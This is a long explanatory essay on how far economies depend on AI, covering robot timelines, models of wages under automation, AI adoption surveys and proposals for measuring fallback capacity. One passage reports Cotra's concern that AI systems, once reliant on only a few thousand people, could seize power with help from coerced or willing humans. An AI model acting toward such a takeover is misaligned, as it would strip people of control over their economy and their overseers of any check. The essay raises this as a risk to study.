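Lee's main doubt is about robots. The human hand is full of touch sensors, moves precisely and heals when it is cut. A robot would be too expensive to use, however clever its software, if it had to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, durable robots. Six years ago he expected sidewalk delivery robots to be everywhere soon. They worked well and the company behind them has grown, but they are still uncommon.

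Cotra thinks humanoid robots are limited more by their software than by their bodies, so better AI could quickly make existing designs useful. She believes factories already build thousands or tens of thousands of them a year. If production started at 10,000 a year and doubled annually, the total built would reach about 10 million after ten years and pass 100 million in the fourteenth. Her ten-year forecast therefore requires faster growth, or an AI population that can manage with far fewer robots than Lee expects. She also thinks very capable AI might do without humanoid robots by inventing tiny machines that copy themselves.

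Lee also objects that much of what workers know has never been written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

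Lee also questions how profitable automation would be. Replacing the staff of a chip factory would save their salaries, but the factory might not run much faster. Cotra expects the profit to come from building more factories, since demand for AI chips is already straining TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but suspects that scarce expertise, rather than routine work, limits their number. The interviewer, Clara Collier, points out that the profit motive is also weaker further up the supply chain, where few companies would spend heavily on automating the production of one obscure component. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots could learn thousands of minor jobs at once, much as language models learned to write both code and essays.

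Lee expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99% of a job and a person to do the rest, because that is cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. A mine in Chile that needed a person for only 1% of the work would still need someone in Chile. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and thinks the number could eventually fall to thousands. Lee doubts that thousands would ever be enough while machines still needed any human help.

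### What AI agents can finish alone

Some of the most direct data on machines working alone come from AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents are speeding up this research and where their performance is still uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that, without human help, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks that involved writing inference code. In September, Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reported that the company's agents produced more than three days of research output for each day that a human researcher worked, which would put the machine share of output above 75%.

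These figures don't show what would happen if the researchers left, because people chose the tasks, judged the results and dealt with the failures. Suppose a project consists of ten such tasks in a row, and an agent has a 46% chance of completing each. Its chance of finishing the whole project without help is 0.46¹⁰, or about 1 in 2,400. If it could recognise its own failures and try each task up to three times, with the same chance each time, it would finish the project about 18% of the time. An agent that kept making the same mistake would do much worse. Even a 100% completion rate would not show whether agents could choose worthwhile projects.

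A removal test would leave a group of agents to run a research programme for several months, with nobody to set goals or rescue them, and compare their progress with an ordinary team's. Cotra guesses that AI research without people would stop within weeks, though she says this is "not entirely obvious". She also expects nobody to notice when agents first become adequate to do research without people, because no company would hand its research over to agents that could barely manage it.

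### If machines can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen to wages if machines could eventually do all work. He assumes that the supply of computing grows without limit, and that computers, with robots where necessary, can do every kind of job using a finite amount of computing. He includes jobs such as therapy, where he supposes that enough computing could make up for the missing human touch. He also assumes that markets are competitive, so workers and computers are both paid their marginal products.

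Restrepo divides work into two kinds. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, such as producing energy and maintaining infrastructure. It can grow without more supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics. Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

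output = A × (C + H),

where C is the amount of computing, H is the computing it would take to replace everyone's work, and A is the output from one unit of computing. People and machines no longer multiply each other's output, as the farmer and the tractor do. Their contributions simply add up.

Suppose H is 100 and A is $1.

| Computing (C) | Output | Total wages | Labour share | Loss from removing people |
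|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200 | $100 | 50% | 50% |
| 900 | $1,000 | $100 | 10% | 10% |
| 9,900 | $10,000 | $100 | 1% | 1% |

The labour share tends to zero because computing keeps growing while H stays the same. Wages don't disappear, because a worker saves the computing that a machine would otherwise use. If replacing someone would take $60,000 worth of computing a year, they earn $60,000, and their wage is still $60,000 after output has grown fiftyfold. People who do supplementary work earn less than the cost of replacing them, because firms would automate their jobs if they earned more.

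Restrepo's own figures suggest this limit is a long way off. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers together could perform about 10²¹. That would match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. However, software may be able to do a job with far less computing than a brain uses.

Restrepo also argues that total wages would be higher than before the change. A group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so in a competitive economy they must earn at least that much outside it. The argument applies only to workers as a whole, and some could lose heavily. It also assumes that labour and computing are the only scarce inputs. If the zone needed land, the workers would have to outbid the AI economy for it.

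Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, are less confident about pay and conclude that wages could rise or fall. In one of their models, workers use equipment. As robots become more efficient, investors fund robots instead of tools for people, so an hour of human work produces less. Restrepo's comparison excludes this loss because his workers start with no computing to lose. Most people now work with machines they don't own, so his result is less reassuring than it first seems.

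Restrepo uses "missed" to mean that living standards would fall noticeably if people stopped working. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped today. In the last row of the table, everyone could stop and output would fall by only 1%, even though total wages are the same as in the first row. People can therefore keep earning a living after their work is no longer needed.

### If a few tasks still need people

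Production would still depend on people if machines could not do some essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call such tasks "weak links". A hospital whose software can plan 1,000 operations a day can still perform only 10 if its surgeons can do no more than that. In their model the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, so doing more of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another.

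Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Over the same period capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%, so people did 19% of the tasks in 2023 but received 58% of the income. The task figures are rough because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks and judge which ones machines did, a measurement they call "heroic". Even if the true figure for 2023 were well below 81%, machines could have done most of the tasks while production still depended entirely on people for the rest.

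The model also implies that very capable machines could add surprisingly little to output. If AI could do an unlimited amount of the cognitive work that now accounts for a third of GDP, output would rise by less than a fifth, because the remaining work would still limit it. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that growth will speed up greatly only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

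If machines can do unlimited work in 95% of tasks but can never do the other 5%, output rises about 3.6-fold and then grows only as fast as people get better at the remaining tasks. The machines' work becomes so plentiful that it is almost free, like the fifty-cent will. Capital's share of income therefore falls towards zero, even though production would stop without the machines, just as it would without people.

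Restrepo's model and this one predict opposite futures for the machine share of income because they differ on whether machines ever take over the last few tasks. Growth figures may not settle the question for a long time. When Jones and Tonetti assume that machines keep improving at their historical rate, growth follows nearly the same path for the next 75 years whether or not some tasks always need people. If machines everywhere improved as fast as they have in the computer industry, the two growth paths would diverge well before 2060.

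People can also keep a job after machines can do most of its tasks. Edhan and Hellman (2026) assume in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* that a job needs a person until machines can do all of its core tasks. If machines can do 90% of tasks, spread at random across jobs, the chance that they can do all the core tasks of a job that has ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so people would hold the other 65% of such jobs. In practice, employers might combine the leftover tasks into fewer jobs. In this model, the number of jobs and total labour income fall at about the same rate near full automation, so average pay in the remaining jobs can hold steady or rise.

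### When automation pays for itself

People also support automation with their savings, which help to pay for data centres and robots through bank deposits and pension funds. Edhan and Hellman define "automation breakaway" as the point at which this money is no longer necessary. They treat AI as artificial labour, which does the work of a person but which investors can own and expand like any other capital. Breakaway comes when

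savings from the income of capital and artificial labour ≥ the investment needed to maintain the machines and continue automating.

The table gives invented figures for two economies.

| Per $100 of output | Machines do 50% of tasks | Machines do 95% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Income of capital and artificial labour | $60 | $90 |
| Amount saved from it | $36 | $27 |
| Investment needed | $30 | $30 |
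| Needed from workers' savings | $0 | $3 |

The half-automated economy has reached breakaway, although it still needs people for half of its tasks. The other economy has not, because its owners spend most of their income. Breakaway can therefore come long before full automation, or only after machines have taken over nearly everything. Automation can bring an economy closer to breakaway even when it reduces output, if enough income moves from workers to owners and the owners save enough of it.

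Breakaway doesn't necessarily mean lower pay either. In Edhan and Hellman's main model, more artificial labour reduces people's earnings only if its elasticity of substitution with human labour is above 1 divided by physical capital's share of income. If that share were a third, the elasticity would have to be above 3. Below that threshold, more artificial labour would raise people's earnings. Trammell and Korinek describe a similar separation in production, where machines can build more machines without help but people are still needed to make consumer goods. In one special case, labour's share of those goods stays constant while output grows rapidly.

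Workers' savings may give them little influence today. Trammell and Korinek cite research finding that people who live mainly on wages save a smaller share of their income than people who live mainly on capital. Savers also rarely act together, and one worker who stopped paying into a pension would not slow the construction of data centres.

### Needed together, replaceable one by one

Workers who are indispensable as a group don't necessarily have bargaining power as individuals. Suppose a country's production needs 10,000 technicians to keep its data centres running. Without any technicians, output would fall to zero, however many people have the skills. But if 50,000 people have them, an owner can easily replace anyone who asks for more, and pay will stay close to what the other 40,000 earn elsewhere. If only 9,000 people have them, some machines stand idle and owners compete for every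 technician.

Competition between employers can raise pay even for people who are individually replaceable. In the economy where machines can never do 5% of tasks, machines are so plentiful that an extra worker on the remaining tasks adds a great deal of output, so owners bid up wages. This happens only if people who lose other jobs can learn the remaining tasks, and if adding workers to those tasks still increases output. If the last human task were watching 10,000 control panels, a million extra applicants would lower pay without increasing output.

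In Restrepo's model, workers with scarce skills earn a premium as long as machines can't do their work. The premium disappears when machines take over the last task that only those workers could do. It falls gradually if a shortage of computing power is holding automation back, but can fall suddenly if the only thing missing was a new algorithm.

High wages can hasten automation. Suppose a robot that could do a technician's job costs $200,000 a year. No owner would use one while technicians earn $80,000, but an owner might if a strike raised their pay to $250,000. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if machines can do a job, however expensively, rising wages will eventually make them profitable to use.

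Workers have much more power when they act together, especially if their task is a weak link. Jones warns that damage to one link can do great harm when everything else depends on it, and a strike could exploit the same weakness. Ten thousand technicians could organise more easily than tens of millions of miners, drivers and engineers. But a small group is also easier to threaten or bribe. Cotra worries that once AI systems needed only a few thousand people, they could take power with help from a small number who were coerced or willing. A human owner could do the same by paying the technicians generously and ignoring everyone else, who would have no work to withhold.

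## What data would a measure of dependence need?

Economic statistics describe an economy in which people and machines both work, so they contain little about what would happen if either stopped. The table lists seven things you would need to know to judge how far people depend on AI.

| What to know | Existing data | What is missing | Who could fill the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's value added | AI GDP, a private estimate | An official category for AI | Statistical offices, using AI companies' sales records |
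| Use by task and firm | Census surveys, AI companies' usage data | How heavily each firm relies on AI | Census Bureau and AI companies together |
| Ease of substitution | Elasticities from past price changes | Anything on a long or complete stop | Researchers, using outages and trials |
| Fallback capacity | A few outages and skill experiments | Regular tests | Employers and their regulators |
| Ownership of income | Wealth surveys, National Transfer Accounts | Income from AI, separate from other profits | Tax authorities and central banks |
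| Concentration of suppliers | AI companies' revenue, EU banks' supplier registers | Which services share a data centre or model | Financial and competition regulators |
| Who makes spending decisions | Occasional surveys of managers | Whether a person or a program chose each purchase | Banks and card networks |

### What official statistics record

Countries compile GDP using an international rulebook, the System of National Accounts. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, explain that the rulebook's 2025 edition classifies AI as a distinct type of software. Most countries plan to adopt this edition around 2029 or 2030. Their accounts could then show how much firms invest in AI, but not the value of AI features inside a word processor or search engine.

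Coyle and Poquiz also warn that tables of what industries buy from each other can miss a change in how people work. If such tables had existed when steam power arrived, they would have shown more engines going into the cotton industry and more cotton coming out. To see the factory system emerge, a statistician would also have had to count factories and textile workers in towns.

The latest official figures on AI use come from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, reports that 25.0% of US businesses with employees used AI in the two weeks to 1 November 2026, up from 17.3% a year earlier.

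The bureau has changed the wording of the question twice, as described in Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Until November 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. It then began asking about "any of its business functions", which include accounting and marketing. In *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, Goldschlag reports that this change alone raised the rate from 10% to 17%. Since 19 October 2026, because of an executive order, the bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The rate was 24.6% in the last round with the old wording and 24.2% in the first with the new, a difference within the usual variation between rounds.

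Other sources give much higher rates. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026, but that figure comes from customers of Ramp, an expense-management company, and Goldschlag cautions that they are not representative of all firms. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI.

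Even within one survey, the rate of AI use depends on whether every firm counts equally. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of US firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms were weighted by their number of employees. In the first figure, a bakery with three staff counts as much as a bank with 30,000.

None of these rates measures reliance. A firm that used AI once to write an advertisement counts the same as one that could not operate without it. Surveys of spending would help a little. The Census Bureau planned to ask about AI expenses in the 2025 round of its Annual Integrated Economic Survey, but by mid-2026 it had published results only for 2023. In Britain, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026*, from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, covers spending on AI and who in a firm decides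 to deploy it.

The Census Bureau could ask firms directly, "If AI were unavailable for the next two weeks, how much of your normal output could you produce?" Firms have been fairly good at predicting their own adoption of AI. In the survey that Bonney and colleagues used, firms' answers implied an adoption rate of 22% within six months, and the rate was almost that by July 2026. Predicting output without AI would be harder, because few firms have tried working without it. The volunteers in South Korea who gave up AI for four days often underestimated how long their work would take.

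### AI as rented capital

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary draft from April, treat AI as a kind of capital that combines software, data and computing power. They propose tracking its spread through two numbers: the share of income that goes to AI capital, and its rental price, which is the cost of using one unit of it for a year. An owner who rents out a server has to recover three costs:

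rental price = purchase price × (required return + wear + yearly fall in the purchase price).

For a $10,000 server with a required return of 5%, wear of 15% and a yearly price fall of 30%, the rent is $5,000. A year later an identical new server costs $7,000 and the rent is $3,500. Rent and purchase price both fall by 30%, so the price of a cloud service can stand in for the price of the equipment behind it. (The draft subtracts the fall in price, but its own definitions imply that it should be added, since the owner bears that loss too.)

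The price of AI and the income it earns together indicate how easily AI and labour replace each other. As AI gets cheaper, its income rises relative to wages if the elasticity of substitution is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. A statistician who observed both the price and the income could therefore infer the elasticity that the two-input formula requires.

Cloud services make the income from AI capital hard to observe. A law firm might have fees of $100 a year, wages of $65 and no purchases from other firms. If it owns an AI system whose use is worth $10 a year, AI capital earns 10% of its value added. If it rents the same system for $10, the payment counts as a purchase from another firm, so the law firm's value added drops to $90 and AI capital's share of it is zero. The $10 appears in the cloud company's accounts. National totals hardly change, but the statistics record the income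 in the industry that owns the AI system, even when another industry could not operate without it.

The 2025 rulebook solves part of this problem. Bontadini and colleagues explain that it treats a long contract for dedicated cloud hardware as the user's own investment if the user bears the operating risk. It does the same for software licences of a year or more. But most firms buy AI by subscription or pay per use, and those payments still count as ordinary purchases.

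In US data up to 2024, Bontadini and colleagues find that the income share of digital capital rose sharply from 2017, mostly in the industries that produce software. It rose only modestly in other industries, though their share is appreciably higher when their payments for cloud computing are counted. The study could not separate AI from other cloud computing, so this is weak evidence about AI.

The rental price is just as uncertain. Bontadini and colleagues divided the launch prices of leading AI models from March 2023 to March 2026 by the models' scores on a capability index from the research group Epoch AI. By this measure, the price fell 38.5% a year, with an error range of 14% to 56%. At that rate, a dollar buys about 1.6 times as much each year, compared with 35 times on Korinek and McKelvey's estimate.

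Part of the gap comes from the scale. Epoch AI's index gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 130 points and GPT-5 150, so dividing by the score counts GPT-5 as only 15% better. But the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the ranking would stay the same, but GPT-5 would count as 67% better. An index of this kind can rank models by capability, but not show how many units of the older model the newer one is worth.

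Bontadini and colleagues also estimate elasticities of substitution, using data from 12 countries and nine industries between 1998 and 2019. They find an elasticity of 0.54 between capital and labour, and 0.39 between software and all other inputs. When they split capital into three kinds and let firms adjust all their inputs at once, every elasticity is between 0.38 and 0.89. They then simulate a fall of 10% a year in the price of computing and software. In the simulation, spending on these inputs shrinks to nothing within 30 years and labour's share rises, much as spending on simple wills collapsed when they became cheap.

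These elasticities come from small price changes in the years before modern language models, so they are a poor guide to the effects of a complete stop. Bontadini and colleagues add that hidden cloud payments lower such estimates, and that AI could change how firms combine tasks, which might raise the elasticities above 1.

### Proposals and reporting laws

Most of Goldschlag's eleven proposals use existing US government surveys and records. The Annual Business Survey, which covers at least 300,000 firms, would include questions about AI every year instead of occasionally. Employers would report in a monthly survey of job openings how many people they had hired or laid off because of AI. Payroll records from state unemployment insurance would include each worker's occupation, which Washington state already requires employers to report. AI companies would share customer records with statistical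 agencies under strict privacy rules, so that researchers could compare hiring at firms that buy AI with hiring at firms that don't.

None of the eleven would measure what a firm could do without AI, but agencies could also use shared customer records for that. AI companies know exactly when their services fail. If agencies matched those times to customers' daily sales, they could treat every outage as a small natural experiment, comparing businesses that lost AI for four hours with similar ones whose supplier kept running. This would require no new questionnaire.

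Brookings' *Counting AI* (2026), by Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson, proposes a Generative AI Intensity Index. AI companies already meter the tokens their models process. They would convert these counts into a common unit and report totals by industry and region, following standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The index would be available quickly. It would also distinguish heavy users from light ones, which the Census Bureau's yes-or-no question cannot do.

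But tokens measure how much people use AI, not how hard it would be to replace. Models write longer answers each year, so the index could rise even if people asked the same questions. Goldschlag also doubts that AI companies know enough about their customers to assign them to industries. For example, a bank that uses AI in its branches, call centres and property business may have only one account.

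For the longer term, Brookings recommends a satellite account for AI. This is a statistical table, kept beside the main national accounts, that gathers data on one activity spread across many industries. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis has already produced one for the digital economy. An AI account would cover chips, data centres, AI services and unpaid work at home. It could fill the first row of the table of data needs, but it would provide little information about fallback capacity.

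Goldschlag reports that two bills in Congress and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan would coordinate such work through an AI Workforce Research Hub. Senators from both parties have also asked the statistical agencies to count hires, job postings and layoffs that result from AI. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a separate bill that would require large companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor.

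Employers' reports of whether automation caused layoffs may be unreliable. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers this question on its form for announcing mass layoffs, and in the first months no employer ticked the box. AI may not have caused any of those layoffs, but companies also have little reason to say so if it did. Goldschlag expects these questions to become less useful anyway, because a firm that has reorganised around AI can't easily tell which staffing changes AI caused.

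The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025, comes closest of any law to measuring dependence. Firms must keep a register of their technology suppliers. For services behind critical functions, the register records how hard the supplier would be to replace, whether the firm has an exit plan and what would happen if the service stopped. Firms must also test their continuity plans every year and report serious incidents. British banks and insurers have to set a maximum tolerable disruption for each important service and show that they can stay within it. Regulators could extend either approach to hospitals, water companies and power grids.

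### Data that nobody collects routinely

Outside a few regulated industries, hardly anyone gathers the four kinds of data that would say most about fallback capacity.

A planned trial would provide the most direct data. An insurer could switch off its claims software for a week in five of its 20 offices, chosen at random, and compare them with the other 15. If the five offices settle 60 claims a day each and the others settle 100, the loss of output in the first week is 40%. Someone would also have to check the quality of the decisions, since staff under pressure might approve every claim. Trials that could injure people, such as those in intensive care, should be run in a simulator.

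Managers who want a good result from the trial can choose a quiet week, bring in extra staff, or prepare work in advance. If each of the five offices sets aside 100 finished claims beforehand and releases 20 a day, the apparent loss drops from 40% to 20%. Employees may also use an AI service on their own phones. A regulator could prevent most of this by picking the dates at short notice and counting only work begun and completed during the trial.

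Recovery times are easier to collect because every real outage produces one, but people can define recovery in different ways. For example, a hospital's scheduling system might fail at 9 a.m. The hospital declares an incident at 11, the system returns at 1 p.m., and staff clear the backlog two days later. The hospital could truthfully report a recovery time of two hours, four hours or two days. The most useful figure for measuring dependence is how long staff took to reach, say, 80% of normal output while the system was still down, but hospitals rarely record it.

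Manual staffing means the number of people who could do the work by hand, compared with the number required. Training certificates are a poor measure of it. A hospital might list 12 people who can run its pharmacy by hand, but if five of them are also on the laboratory's list and another three have not practised for years, only four are left. An accurate count would include only people who had done the work unaided in the past year, with each person assigned to one job and every shift checked for cover.

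Measuring supply-chain exposure requires data on suppliers' suppliers. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of suppliers' percentage shares. A company that divides its AI spending equally among three services has an index of about 3,300. If all three run in the same data centre, the index is 10,000, the maximum, when calculated by data centre, and one fire could stop all three services. Firms may report only the first figure, because they don't know the second or because their suppliers keep it secret. Coyle and Poquiz point out that the data centres may also be in several countries, so a government would need more detailed trade statistics to measure its exposure to foreign suppliers.

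Similar records could show who makes spending decisions. In 2025, Visa and Mastercard both announced systems that let AI agents pay by card and mark those payments as different from a person's own. Counting the marked payments would give a minimum figure for spending carried out by software, but it would miss purchases that a person approves without thinking. If a manager accepts 500 orders a day from a purchasing program and changes none of them, the company records 500 human decisions. The share of suggestions that people change would be more informative, though it would also be low if the program's suggestions were good.

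Companies' incentives affect all of these data. Companies will understate their dependence if they expect stricter rules and overstate it if they hope for a subsidy. Random inspections would help, as they do with tax returns. Governments should probably publish only totals for whole industries, because a list of hospitals that can't work without their computers would be useful to criminals.

### Calories or yen

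Even when data are complete and honestly reported, someone has to choose the unit. Japan's agriculture ministry publishes the country's food self-sufficiency ratio every year in both calories and money. In the 2023 fiscal year, Japan produced 38% of its food by calories and 61% by monetary value.

Japan's food self-sufficiency is higher when measured by value than by calories, and both figures are correct. Japan grows most of its own vegetables, which are expensive per calorie, and imports most of its wheat, soybeans and animal feed, which are cheap per calorie. A household that eats $6 worth of Japanese vegetables with 200 calories, and $4 worth of imported flour with 1,800, is 60% self-sufficient by value and 10% by calories. If the price of vegetables doubles, its self-sufficiency by value rises to 75%, although nobody has grown more food.

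The calorie figure also depends on how the ministry attributes food to domestic production. It counts meat and eggs as domestic only to the extent that the animals ate Japanese feed. If it counted all livestock raised in Japan as domestic, the figure would be about 47%. Measuring dependence on machines involves the same kind of choice, such as whether to credit a tractor's output to the tractor or to the people who built it.

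Neither ratio shows whether Japan could feed itself in a blockade, so the ministry also estimates how many calories the country could produce if farmers used all available land for staple crops. A diet based on potatoes and sweet potatoes would provide enough calories for everyone, while one based on rice and wheat would fall short. This estimate of fallback capacity assumes that farmers would still have enough fuel, fertiliser and machinery, much of which depends on imports.

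Estimates of dependence on AI can differ just as widely when measured in dollars, tokens, tasks or hours. The best unit for finding out whether people could get by without AI is usually the thing they would lack, such as patients treated or litres of clean water.

### One index or several numbers

Governments often want a single score. Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, proposes one for the effects of automation on society:

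Human Utility Factor = agency × wellbeing × economic stability.

Agency combines employment, adequate pay and how people use the hours that automation frees. Wellbeing depends on time for family and rest, and economic stability depends on average income, inequality and employment. The score multiplies these three parts, so a zero in any of them makes the whole score zero. A score above 1 is supposed to mean that automation has made people better off.

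As long as no part is zero, a high value in one part can make up for a low value in another, and the exponents determine by how much. Kandasamy raises growth in family time and growth in rest time each to the power of 0.5. The table compares two imaginary countries in which both kinds of time have grown by the same factor.

| | Country X | Country Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Growth in family and rest time | 2.0 times | 1.3 times |
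| Economic stability | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Score with both exponents at 0.5 | 1.40 | 1.24 |
| Score with both exponents at 0.25 | 0.99 | 1.08 |

Country X ranks higher with the first pair of exponents, and Country Y with the second. No data about either country could show which pair is right, because the exponents represent how much free time is worth compared with work and pay.

Kandasamy's rankings change in a similar way. With one set of assumptions, an economy modelled on the Netherlands and Sweden has the highest peak score, 1.995, ahead of those modelled on Canada (1.373) and the United States (0.895). In a later simulation with different settings, the Canadian version leads with 2.355, and the Dutch-Swedish version comes last with 1.859, just behind the American one.

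The score can also reward an outcome it was meant to prevent. When Kandasamy trained simulated governments, firms and workers to maximise it, they automated 30 to 40 hours of the working week. Free time rose so much that the score reached 1.4 to 1.7, although wages had fallen below a living wage. Kandasamy therefore recommends enforcing a minimum level of redistribution separately. The formula also has no term for fallback capacity, so a country's score would not fall if its people forgot how to run the waterworks.

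Separate indicators avoid hiding these choices. Here are invented figures for two more countries.

| | Country P | Country Q |
|---|---|---|
| Working-age adults whose household earnings cover necessities | 55% | 85% |
| Normal output possible after a week without AI | 80% | 40% |
| Normal output possible after a year without AI | 90% | 65% |
| AI services that rely on the largest cloud provider | 35% | 90% |
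| AI profits that go to the poorer half of households | 2% | 10% |

Country P would cope much better with a cyberattack, but Country Q gives more of its people a living. A welfare ministry would be right to worry about P, and a civil-defence agency would be right to worry about Q. An average of the five rows would hide the problem each country most needs to fix.

A table is harder to put in a headline than a single number, and politicians can quote whichever row suits them. The OECD's Better Life Index, which compares living conditions across countries, deals with this by publishing separate scores and letting readers set the weights. A statistical office could do the same for dependence on AI, so that anyone who preferred a single number would have to choose the weights.
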